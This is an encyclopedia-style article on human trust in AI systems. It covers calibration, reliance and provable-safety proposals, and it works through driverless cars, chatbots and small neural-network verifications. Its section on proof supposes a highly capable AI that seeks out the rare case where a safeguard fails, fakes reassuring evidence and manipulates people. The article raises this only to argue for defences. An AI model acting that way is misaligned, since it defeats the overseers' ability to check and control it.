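# Trust in AI systems and what proofs and tests of safety can establish

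## Trust, reliance and evidence of safety: the basic terms

Psychologists, engineers and philosophers who study trust in artificial intelligence ask when people are willing to depend on AI systems, when they ought to, and what kind of evidence should settle the matter. Much of the work starts from the observation that public confidence in a system is often far out of line with its safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Yet 71% of American adults say they would be not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

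About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People may trust a chatbot too much and keep taking its advice even when it is repeatedly wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard two-option questions about physics, probability and logic with a chatbot. When participants never learned the right answers, a chatbot that had consistently given wrong advice persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than one that had always been right.

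However, 70% of the 1,503 Americans surveyed in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking its output, roughly three quarters said they do so at least some of the time. The participants in the chatbot experiment were told not to look anything up, so their results probably overstate how often people who can use a search engine would accept a wrong answer. But people who say they check may still miss errors.

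### Trust, reliance and distrust

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one feels about the system. Trust is an attitude, and its most common definition in research on machines comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of why people use automated equipment badly. They define trust as the attitude that a system or person will help achieve one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Both conditions matter, because someone who already knows the outcome or has nothing to lose by it does not need trust.

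A person can rely on someone without trusting them. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) gives the example of a client who knows that a tax adviser is slapdash, but also knows that the adviser's boss regularly audits the work. The client has good reason to hand over the tax return, and so relies on the adviser without trusting him. Lee and See point out that trust can also exist without reliance, since an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

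This makes trust hard to measure. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but then changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. An opinion poll on driverless cars records how people expect to feel in one, whereas the chatbot experiment recorded what people did. The two results therefore cannot be placed on a single scale to show that people trust chatbots more than driverless cars.

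Some philosophers define trust more narrowly than Lee and See do, for example by requiring an expectation of goodwill, and conclude that, strictly speaking, nobody can trust a machine. Most empirical researchers set that question aside because people talk and act as though they can trust machines.

Distrust is a settled expectation that a system or person will fail one or act against one, so it is possible to lack trust without distrusting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the case of someone who does not ask a colleague for help because the colleague is very busy. This person does not rely on the colleague, but does not distrust them either. Similarly, a person who has never thought about driverless cars neither relies on them nor distrusts them. Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of what a machine can do, but "under-trust" is a better name for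 that shortfall, since someone can be mildly reluctant to use a good machine without expecting it to fail.

A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it for a given task. A program that plans routes well may be bad at reading X-rays. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is the impression people form, often from few cues. Engineers can work directly on the system's properties but have much less control over that impression. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it is.

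### What "safe" means

A system is safe when the probability of stated harms, under stated conditions of use, is below a stated limit. A claim of safety is incomplete if it leaves out the harms, the conditions or the limit, and changing any of them can change whether the system counts as safe.

In Waymo's comparison with human drivers, the harm is a crash in which someone dies or suffers an incapacitating injury. The conditions are driving with no human at the wheel, on surface streets in the areas the company serves. The limit is the crash rate of the average human driver in the same places. The comparison does not cover driving through heavy snow, or other kinds of harm, such as harm from what the company does with its camera footage. The limit could also be stricter. A draft of new United Nations rules used the standard of a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected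 Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That standard is harder to meet than the average, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

A system can be safe in this sense and still do its job badly. On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes pause to request confirmation that it is making the safest choice. The company said its cars got through 7,000 dark signals. But many cars froze, and Newsday (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them, and that the company suspended the service for a time. A fleet could have several such days and keep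 its rate of serious injuries very low, while being of little use to passengers. The same behaviour might count as unsafe if the list of harms included delaying ambulances.

Engineers and regulators mostly have probabilities in mind when they call something safe. Philosophers of knowledge sometimes use the word differently. For Pritchard, an outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but very nearly jams on every pull. It is reliable but, by his definition, not safe.

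### When trust and safety do not match

A system may be safe or unsafe, and its user may or may not trust it, which gives four combinations. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) contains a similar matrix.

| | The user trusts the system | The user distrusts the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | Trust fits the system, and the user gets the benefit of it | Under-trust: the user loses the benefit, and may turn to something more dangerous |
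| The system is unsafe | Over-trust: the user suffers harm that more caution would have prevented | Distrust fits the system, and the user has reason to stay away |

Lee and See give real cases of both mismatches. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. One technology can produce both errors. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers who are confused about what their car's assistance features do may distrust them and turn them off, losing the protection, or may over-trust them and stop watching the road.

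The harm from under-trust depends on what the person does instead. Someone who refuses a driverless taxi and takes the train has probably given up very little, but someone who drives home tired instead has taken on a larger risk than the one they were avoiding. Haritz and colleagues note that in medicine, too, rejecting a sound system can do harm.

The table is a simplification. Trust comes in degrees, a different limit can move a system from one row to the other, and an undecided person fits in neither column. The table also doesn't show what people will do, since the client of the slapdash tax adviser distrusts him but uses him anyway.

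### Proofs, tests and safety cases

Assurance is the evidence and argument that someone offers to justify confidence that a system is safe. It comes in several forms.

A formal proof is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a stated conclusion, in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In formal verification, engineers use such a proof to show that a mathematical model of a system meets a precisely written requirement, called the specification. Suppose a car is moving at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, its controller takes *r* seconds to react, and its brakes then reduce its speed by at least *b* metres per second every second. The car travels a distance *vr* before the brakes act. Braking at the minimum rate takes *v/b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so braking adds at most *v*²/(2*b*). The car therefore stops in time if the obstacle is further away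 than *vr* + *v*²/(2*b*) when the controller first detects it. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second per second, that distance is 26.25 metres. The specification here is that the car never touches the obstacle. The assumptions about the road and the obstacle form the world model, the mathematical description of the environment in which the proof applies. Within those assumptions, the result holds for every speed and distance, with no need to test each one. Proofs about real software can be too long for people to check reliably, so engineers often use a proof checker, a program such as Lean that checks each step.

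A test runs the system in particular situations and compares what happens with what ought to happen. Testers may choose the situations deliberately, such as a dummy pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, or draw them at random from the conditions the system will meet. Under the proposed UN rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The result is a count of passes and failures, which, with suitable sampling, statisticians can turn into an estimated failure rate with a margin of error. A track record is the same sort of evidence gathered from ordinary use, where nobody picks the situations. Waymo treats its crash statistics as a check after the fact and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready for the road.

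A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts it with a rule that sets one performance threshold for every vehicle. A safety case starts with a main claim, for instance that a taxi poses no unreasonable risk on certain streets, and breaks it into smaller ones, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, that it stops safely if a sensor fails, and that staff will notice if its performance slips. Each smaller claim needs its own support, such as a proof, a set of tests, an inspection or a monitoring plan. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026 and built it around this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous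 vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also have their safety management systems audited, show that their test environments are credible, and keep reporting how their vehicles perform after release, UN News (2026) reported.

### Is it safe, what shows it, and who knows?

People arguing about trust in AI often treat three questions as one: whether the system is safe, what evidence shows that it is, and who has that evidence.

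Whether a system is safe depends on the system and the conditions it works in. A new model of driverless car might be safer than any human driver when it leaves the factory, before anyone has grounds for saying so. Evidence takes time and work to gather, and until there is enough of it, outsiders can't easily tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

Evidence can also exist without reaching the people who have to decide. In the chatbot experiment, the researchers had set each chatbot's accuracy themselves, but the participants didn't know what it was. When Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time, against 67% for the consistently right one. Waymo publishes a list that lets outside researchers match its crashes to reports held by the federal road-safety agency. A researcher who has worked through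 that list and a passenger who has never heard of it may reasonably trust the same car to different degrees.

People who disagree about what trust in AI should rest on tend to start from different questions. One view is that trust should match a system's measured reliability at the task. Advocates of formal proof hold that reliability measured so far is too weak a basis for trusting very powerful AI, and that its makers should have to prove it safe. Defenders of testing answer that thorough tests and a long record of use are enough, as they are for most of the machines people already trust with their lives. Others argue that a person may reasonably distrust even a safe system, because trust can depend on things that a low rate of harm doesn't show, such as whose interests the system serves.

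## The view that trust should match reliability

The idea that people should trust a system in proportion to its reliability comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and early computer advisers. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) recount its history in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. By the 1980s researchers had noticed that people often took a computer's advice even when it was clearly wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 recent studies of this tendency, called automation bias, in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. Some operators instead ignored control systems they should have heeded. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how a person's trust in a decision aid could come to match what the aid can do. Her ideal, as Kraus et al. (2019) describe it in *The more you know*, was trust that corresponds exactly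 to a system's actual capabilities and performance.

Ten years later Parasuraman and Riley popularised names for the two ways of missing that ideal. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. These alarms often occur because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in 10 of every 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches all 10 but also goes off by mistake in 1% of the other checks. About 100 of its roughly 110 alarms will be false. Operators may learn to ignore the alarm and so miss the real faults.

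Misuse can be just as harmful. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. Calibration is the goal mainly because a campaign that only raises trust will prevent some disuse but cause some misuse, and a campaign of warnings will do the reverse. People can also calibrate their trust in systems that hardly anyone understands. A passenger who could never follow a car's software can still find out how often the car crashes. The same standard applies to every system, so a machine deserves no extra trust for being friendly, familiar or well advertised.

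### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See's 2004 review turned this ideal into a framework with three measures. The first is calibration, which they draw as the diagonal on a graph of trust against capability.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. Suppose a doctor uses three diagnostic programs that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, but expects them to be right 76%, 78% and 81% of the time. The doctor's trust is about right on average. But the doctor trusts the best program only slightly more than the worst, and so will take too much advice from the worst and too little from the best.

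Specificity concerns what exactly the person trusts. With high functional specificity, someone trusts each part or mode of a system according to how good that part is, instead of having one opinion of the whole. With high temporal specificity, they adjust their trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. A passenger whose trust was specific in this way would have expected less of a driverless taxi while San Francisco's traffic lights were out, but would not have thought any worse of it the next morning.

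A person's general willingness to trust machines may not reveal much about how well they use them. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of a machine's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well the machine is performing.

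### When to rely on a system

A person with calibrated trust knows how likely the system is to be right, but to decide whether to rely on it, they also need to know what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, *b* the gain from relying on it when it is right, and *c* the loss from relying on it when it is wrong. If not relying on the system is worth zero, relying on it is worth *p·b* − (1 − *p*)·*c* on average. The person should rely on it when this value is positive, which happens when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.9.

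One system can therefore deserve reliance for one task and not for another. For example, a translation app might be right 95% of the time. If a mistake about what is on a menu does nine times as much harm as a correct translation does good, the threshold is 0.9 and the app exceeds it. For a diner with a severe allergy, a mistake about the ingredients might do 99 times as much harm, which raises the threshold to 0.99, so the diner should ask the waiter. This example assumes the app is equally accurate in both cases, but in practice its accuracy would probably differ between tasks, which is another reason not to trust it equally for all of them.

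The rule can also favour relying on something that is usually wrong. Only about 9% of the alarms in the earlier example are real. But if catching a fault is worth 100 times what it costs to investigate an alarm, the threshold is about 1%, so the operator should investigate every alarm.

Setting the value of not relying at zero is a simplification. If the alternative has some value *v*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *v*)/(*b* + *c*). For someone whose alternative to a driverless taxi is driving home exhausted, *v* is negative. With *b* = 1, *c* = 9 and *v* = −1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

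People can therefore judge a system's reliability perfectly and still misuse it because they are wrong about the stakes or the alternatives. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes of misuse and disuse that operators may not realise they can choose between automatic and manual control, or may misjudge what each option is worth. Better information about reliability also need not change what people do. Mehrotra and colleagues report that Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. These people may have been stubborn, or their new estimate of *p* may have fallen on the same side of their threshold as the old one.

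The *p* in the rule should be the probability for the case at hand, which can be far from the system's average. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, gives the example of a credit-scoring model that does no better overall than a coin toss but is more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. Suppose the model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 5% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers in each group. A loan officer who knows only the 50% average should ignore the model, but one who knows its accuracy for each group can rely on it for salaried applicants and, if there are only two possible verdicts, reverse its verdicts for self-employed ones.

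With chatbots this information is often hard to get. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing a model's average error rate from knowing which of its answers are wrong. Researchers measure the latter by repeatedly pairing a random right answer with a random wrong one and counting how often the model's confidence is higher for the right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. On realistic factual questions, the published results that the paper reviews mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A user with a threshold of 0.95 would have the same problem if they could rely only on the model's confidence.

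### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person accepts a system's correct recommendations and rejects its incorrect ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet most of their individual errors come from accepting incorrect recommendations, which by the usual definition means they relied on it too much.

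Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They look only at cases where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's first judgement, since in other cases nobody can tell whom the person followed. The level of reliance is the share of these disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

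Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is 90% likely to be right on 60 of them and only 40% likely to be right on the other 40, and the person has enough information to tell which are which. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 60 and the person in the 40, and gets 54 + 24 = 78 right on average. Always following the AI would get 70. Someone who follows the AI in 80 cases can get at most 74 right on average, by choosing the 60 good cases and 20 of the others, so relying on the AI too often loses at least four right answers. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss. Someone else might follow the AI in 60 cases, the ideal number, but pick them at random and get only 54 right. Guo and colleagues call all 24 lost answers discrimination loss, the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases.

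Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the gap between their scores and the ideal score came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The ideal score may be too high, because Guo and colleagues calculated it using the experiment's own answers, but their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate.

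If that result is typical, raising or lowering people's overall trust in AI to the right level would do little good by itself. They would also need help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which is closer to what Lee and See meant by specificity. This refines the view that trust should match reliability more than it undermines it.

### Trust that matches by luck

A person's trust can also match a system's reliability by accident. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right to expect good predictions. But if the developer kept the interface and switched to a worse model, the user would trust the worse model just as much.

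Jacovi and colleagues therefore add a causal condition. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the system can do would, at least in principle, change the trust. By this definition, people can place unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model. Such trust does no harm while the model stays good, but companies update their models often, and a user whose trust depends on the interface would not notice if an update made the model worse. Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's failings cause it.

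They also hold that people always trust a system to do some particular thing, which they call a contract. Someone might trust a model to diagnose accurately but not to keep medical records private, and either attitude could be warranted without the other.

The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close, but it compared different chatbots and measured persuasion instead of trust. Under the causal condition, participants who never saw the right answers had little warrant for following even the chatbot that was always right, because the one that was always wrong persuaded people at least as often.

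Evidence of a system's performance can also come second-hand. Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's opinion of a model can give other people warranted trust in it. But they treat trust in the company behind a model as trust between people, and say their definition of warrant does not apply to it. This is a gap, because many users know much more about a company's reputation than about its models' error rates.

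### How experiments measure calibration

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust, found by searching more than 1,000 papers. To qualify, a study had to measure trust, define how capable the system was, and compare the two. An experiment showing only that people trust a system more after it explains itself would not qualify, because it would not show whether the system deserved the added trust. All 96 studies took place online or in laboratories, so they offer little direct evidence of how people calibrate their trust when their own money or safety is at risk.

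*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that many other studies ask people for a single rating of how much they trust a system. A rating of five out of seven can be called too high or too low only after someone decides what level of performance deserves a five. *CRiDiT* (2026) shows the same problem in a test bed that estimates a person's trust and an AI system's trustworthiness while the person is using it. The two estimates came from different kinds of measurement, so the software reported under-trust at the start of every session, before the person and the system had interacted.

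Asking people how likely each answer is to be correct avoids this problem, because trust and reliability are then both measured as probabilities. If people are 80% confident in a set of answers and 60% are correct, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) used this method with answers from several language models. Participants were generally overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and the models' own confidence matched the models' accuracy better than participants' confidence did. Those models are now old, but the same method can be used with newer ones.

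Other researchers measure behaviour, often by counting how many times people agree with the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. One person might agree with all 80 right answers and reject all 20 wrong ones, while another accepts 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both would have an agreement rate of 80%. Agreement also includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers can remove those cases by having people answer before they see the advice, but the number who switch still doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

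Researchers need to record whether the person's first answer was right, whether the advice was right, and what the person did next. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, began with 729 search results and ended with only 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. They excluded several studies because they reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so the results may not carry over to doctors or pilots who know the task well.

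### Decisions with no known right answer

All these measures require someone to know which answers were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that for many decisions nobody knows this. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly states, that path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was reliable and the hiker relied on it, so the hiker's trust still counts as calibrated.

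Benk and Sokol call a decision "small-world" if its options and possible outcomes are known and can be listed, and "large-world" if they are not. They accept that calibration is useful in small worlds but argue that three of its assumptions fail in large ones. First, there may be no known right answer. A map can show which path is shorter, but nobody at the fork could know which one would end without an injury. Second, the goal may not be fixed. The hiker might care about speed, shelter or getting home, and could also wait for the fog to clear or turn back. Third, the standard for judging the advice may change, because advice from an AI can change what a person believes and wants.

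A defender of calibration can reply that the hiker's problem only needs a better formalisation. Guo and colleagues score decisions by their payoffs, so a researcher could include shelter and the risk of injury as well as distance, and judge the tool's advice by that fuller measure. Benk and Sokol answer that nobody can calculate the ideal decision without first knowing the possible outcomes and what each is worth, and that in a large world, finding those things out is most of the task.

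The hiker is perhaps not their best example, because shelter in a thunderstorm is an obvious consideration that a better tool would have included. The moving benchmark is a harder problem. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job, and over a long conversation comes to care more about independence than about money. If they leave and are glad they did, that does not show the advice was right, since the conversation helped create the preferences by which they now judge it. Adding more payoffs to the list would not settle whether the person's earlier or later preferences should determine how much each payoff is worth.

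Benk and Sokol would rather judge the process, by asking whether the person framed the decision well and chose a sensible way of making it. They admit this is difficult and that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They propose a rough hierarchy of the kinds of help an AI could give, from picking an option to working out the goals, but it does not yet provide anything a researcher could score.

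Their objection to calibration is weak for driverless taxis, because the passenger has chosen the destination and anyone can count the crashes. It matters much more for chatbots, which people consult about both kinds of decision, sometimes in the same conversation. The person thinking of leaving their job can check whether the chatbot is right about their pension, and trust it on pensions accordingly. But however many pension questions it answers correctly, they can't infer from that how far to let it influence what they want from their work.

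## The view that powerful AI should be trusted only on proof

A measured error rate reliably predicts a system's behavior only if future cases resemble the ones measured. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this condition fails for an AI system that is much more capable than people and is trying to do harm, or is working for someone who is. Such a system would look for the rare case in which a safeguard fails and bring it about. A lock that only one key in a million can open will almost always stop a burglar who tries keys at random, but not one who can work out the right key's shape.

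Proponents of this view conclude that people should trust very capable AI only within limits that it provably cannot cross, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is mathematically impossible. They still want tests, but don't think passing them is enough, because an intelligent opponent can fake reassuring evidence and manipulate what people believe.

### Why a missing proof matters

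Their main argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation its axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. Suppose the safety property is that an electronic door never unlocks without the right code. The door's computer has a finite number of states, so if no sequence of inputs can open the door without the code, one could in principle prove this by listing every state the computer can reach and checking each one. If there is no proof, some sequence of inputs must open the door without it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that sequence.

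This argument is valid for a finite system that someone has described exactly, but it concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found one. A computer with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could list them all. A system may be safe even if nobody ever finds a proof short enough to use. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that people without a proof can't rule out a flaw that a cleverer opponent would find first. This is a much more serious worry about a superhuman AI than about a driverless taxi, which has few such opponents.

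Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the limits. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. A chip would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. DNA synthesisers and drones would work in the same way. This would stop terrorists from using AI to design a virus, synthesise its DNA or spread it with drones.

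People would control the specifications, and AI would write the programs and the proofs. Most of these programs would be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Networks would learn how to do a task, and other tools would convert what they had learned into code. This conversion is the most speculative step in the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control, in which case the method would arrive too late. They propose instead that a second AI study the first one's network and extract the code from it.

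### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader version of the proposal. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Under this version, developers would have to provide a guarantee only above some threshold of risk or capability. A neural network that nobody understands would be acceptable, as long as someone could show that it meets the specification.

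The guarantee has three parts. The world model describes the results of anything the AI might do. The safety specification describes which of those results are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification within the world model. In the earlier calculation of a car's stopping distance, a few lines of algebra served as the verifier.

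Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs. It might show that a car brakes whenever its camera produces a certain kind of image, but not that the car will avoid hitting anyone. The world model need not predict people's exact movements. It could allow for a pedestrian moving in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The verifier would then have to show that the car is safe whatever the pedestrian does within that limit.

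Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Bottom of the scale | An intermediate level | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
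| Safety specification (levels 0 to 7) | No specification | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

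Developers can mix levels of strictness, for example by modelling a car's sensors much more strictly than the people around it. Specifications are routine for robots and other machines with a narrow job, but much harder to write for a chatbot, because nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice. A rough substitute for that definition may stop working once a capable system optimises for it.

A guarantee can be weaker than a full proof. A level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but when it stops, nobody knows how much it has missed. At level 8, the probability of the cases it has covered is known. If those cases together have a 99.9% chance of occurring and the verifier has found no failures, the probability of failure is at most 0.1%. At level 9, the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. An ordinary proof of safety is the special case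 in which that limit is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

All these figures assume that the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system proved safe within the model will be safe in the world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this minimum probability is only about 90%. Raising the minimum to 99.9% would require *ε* to be about one in a million. Critics doubt that anyone can model an open street that accurately, and defenders reply that every other argument for safety also depends on assumptions about the world.

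Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for developing a theory of how AI systems fail, but a weaker one for insisting on proof, because bridge engineers also depend on tests, inspections and wide safety margins.

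### A verification by hand

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each one multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and a constant, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a tiny network has one such unit, which takes an input *x* and computes *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1). The network's output is *y* = 3 − *h*. The specification is that *y* stays above 1 whenever *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1.

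Doubling *x* gives a number between 1.8 and 2.2, and subtracting 1 gives a number between 0.8 and 1.2. Nothing in that range is negative, so *h* is also between 0.8 and 1.2. The output *y* is 3 − *h*, so it is between 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. So *y* is above 1 for every permitted *x*.

These few steps cover infinitely many inputs. Someone who knew nothing about the network could test a million values of *x* without ruling out a dip in *y* between two of them. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and only about 2.5 million standard 32-bit numbers lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so a tester could try them all. But three such inputs would have about 16 quintillion combinations, and a camera image can have millions of inputs.

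Verifiers for real networks do the same calculation for every unit in a layer and use the resulting ranges as inputs to the next layer. For a network that recognises road signs, an engineer might let the brightness of every pixel in a photograph vary slightly. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for any other label, no such change can alter the network's answer.

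The calculated ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide because they leave out how units vary together. Suppose the tiny network has a second unit, *g* = max(0, 2*x*), and its output is now *g* − *h*. For every permitted *x*, this is 2*x* − (2*x* − 1), which is exactly 1. But a verifier that uses only the separate ranges, 1.8 to 2.2 for *g* and 0.8 to 1.2 for *h*, will calculate that the output is between 0.6 and 1.4. The 0.6 comes from combining the lowest *g* with the highest *h*, although no single *x* produces both, so the verifier can't prove that the output is above 0.7.

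In a deeper network, each layer passes on the excess width from the one before and usually adds more. If every layer doubled the excess, ten layers would multiply it by 1,024, and the final ranges would probably be too wide to prove anything useful.

One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. When *x* is between 0.9 and 1, *g* is at least 1.8 and *h* is at most 1, so the output is at least 0.8. When *x* is between 1 and 1.1, *g* is at least 2 and *h* is at most 1.2, so the output is again at least 0.8. This proves that the output is above 0.7. But splitting the range of each of 100 inputs in half would produce more than 10³⁰ combinations to check.

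Another remedy is to track formulas as well as ranges. A verifier that records *g* as 2*x* and *h* as 2*x* − 1 can cancel the *x* and get exactly 1. However, a unit follows one formula when its total is positive and another when it is negative. If the total could have either sign, the verifier must consider both cases, which can double the work for each such unit, or approximate, which makes the ranges too wide again. Large networks have so many of these units that exact verification becomes impractical.

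*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes another approach for networks that control machines. AI searches for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system runs. Suppose a steering controller at least halves a car's distance from the centre of its lane at every step. The square of that distance, a Lyapunov function, then falls to a quarter or less each time, so the car can't drift away. An engineer only has to prove this for a single step, rather than trace every path the car might take.

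### Why it doesn't matter who wrote a proof

A safety proof for a powerful AI system would probably be too long for anyone to read, and another AI would probably have written it. Defenders of proof say that people could trust it anyway, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can check this with one multiplication, even if they distrust whoever told them.

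Each step in a formal proof cites the rule it uses and the earlier steps it depends on. If one step is "if the light is red, the car stops" and another is "the light is red", a rule of logic allows the next step to be "the car stops". The proof checker compares each step with the pattern of its rule, which requires no knowledge of cars or traffic lights, and rejects the proof if any step does not fit.

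Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a checker for the proof language Metamath. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and it is only 300 lines long, so a programmer can read it and decide whether to trust it. A programmer who trusts the checker doesn't need to trust the author of a proof it accepts. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write programs and proofs but not the checker.

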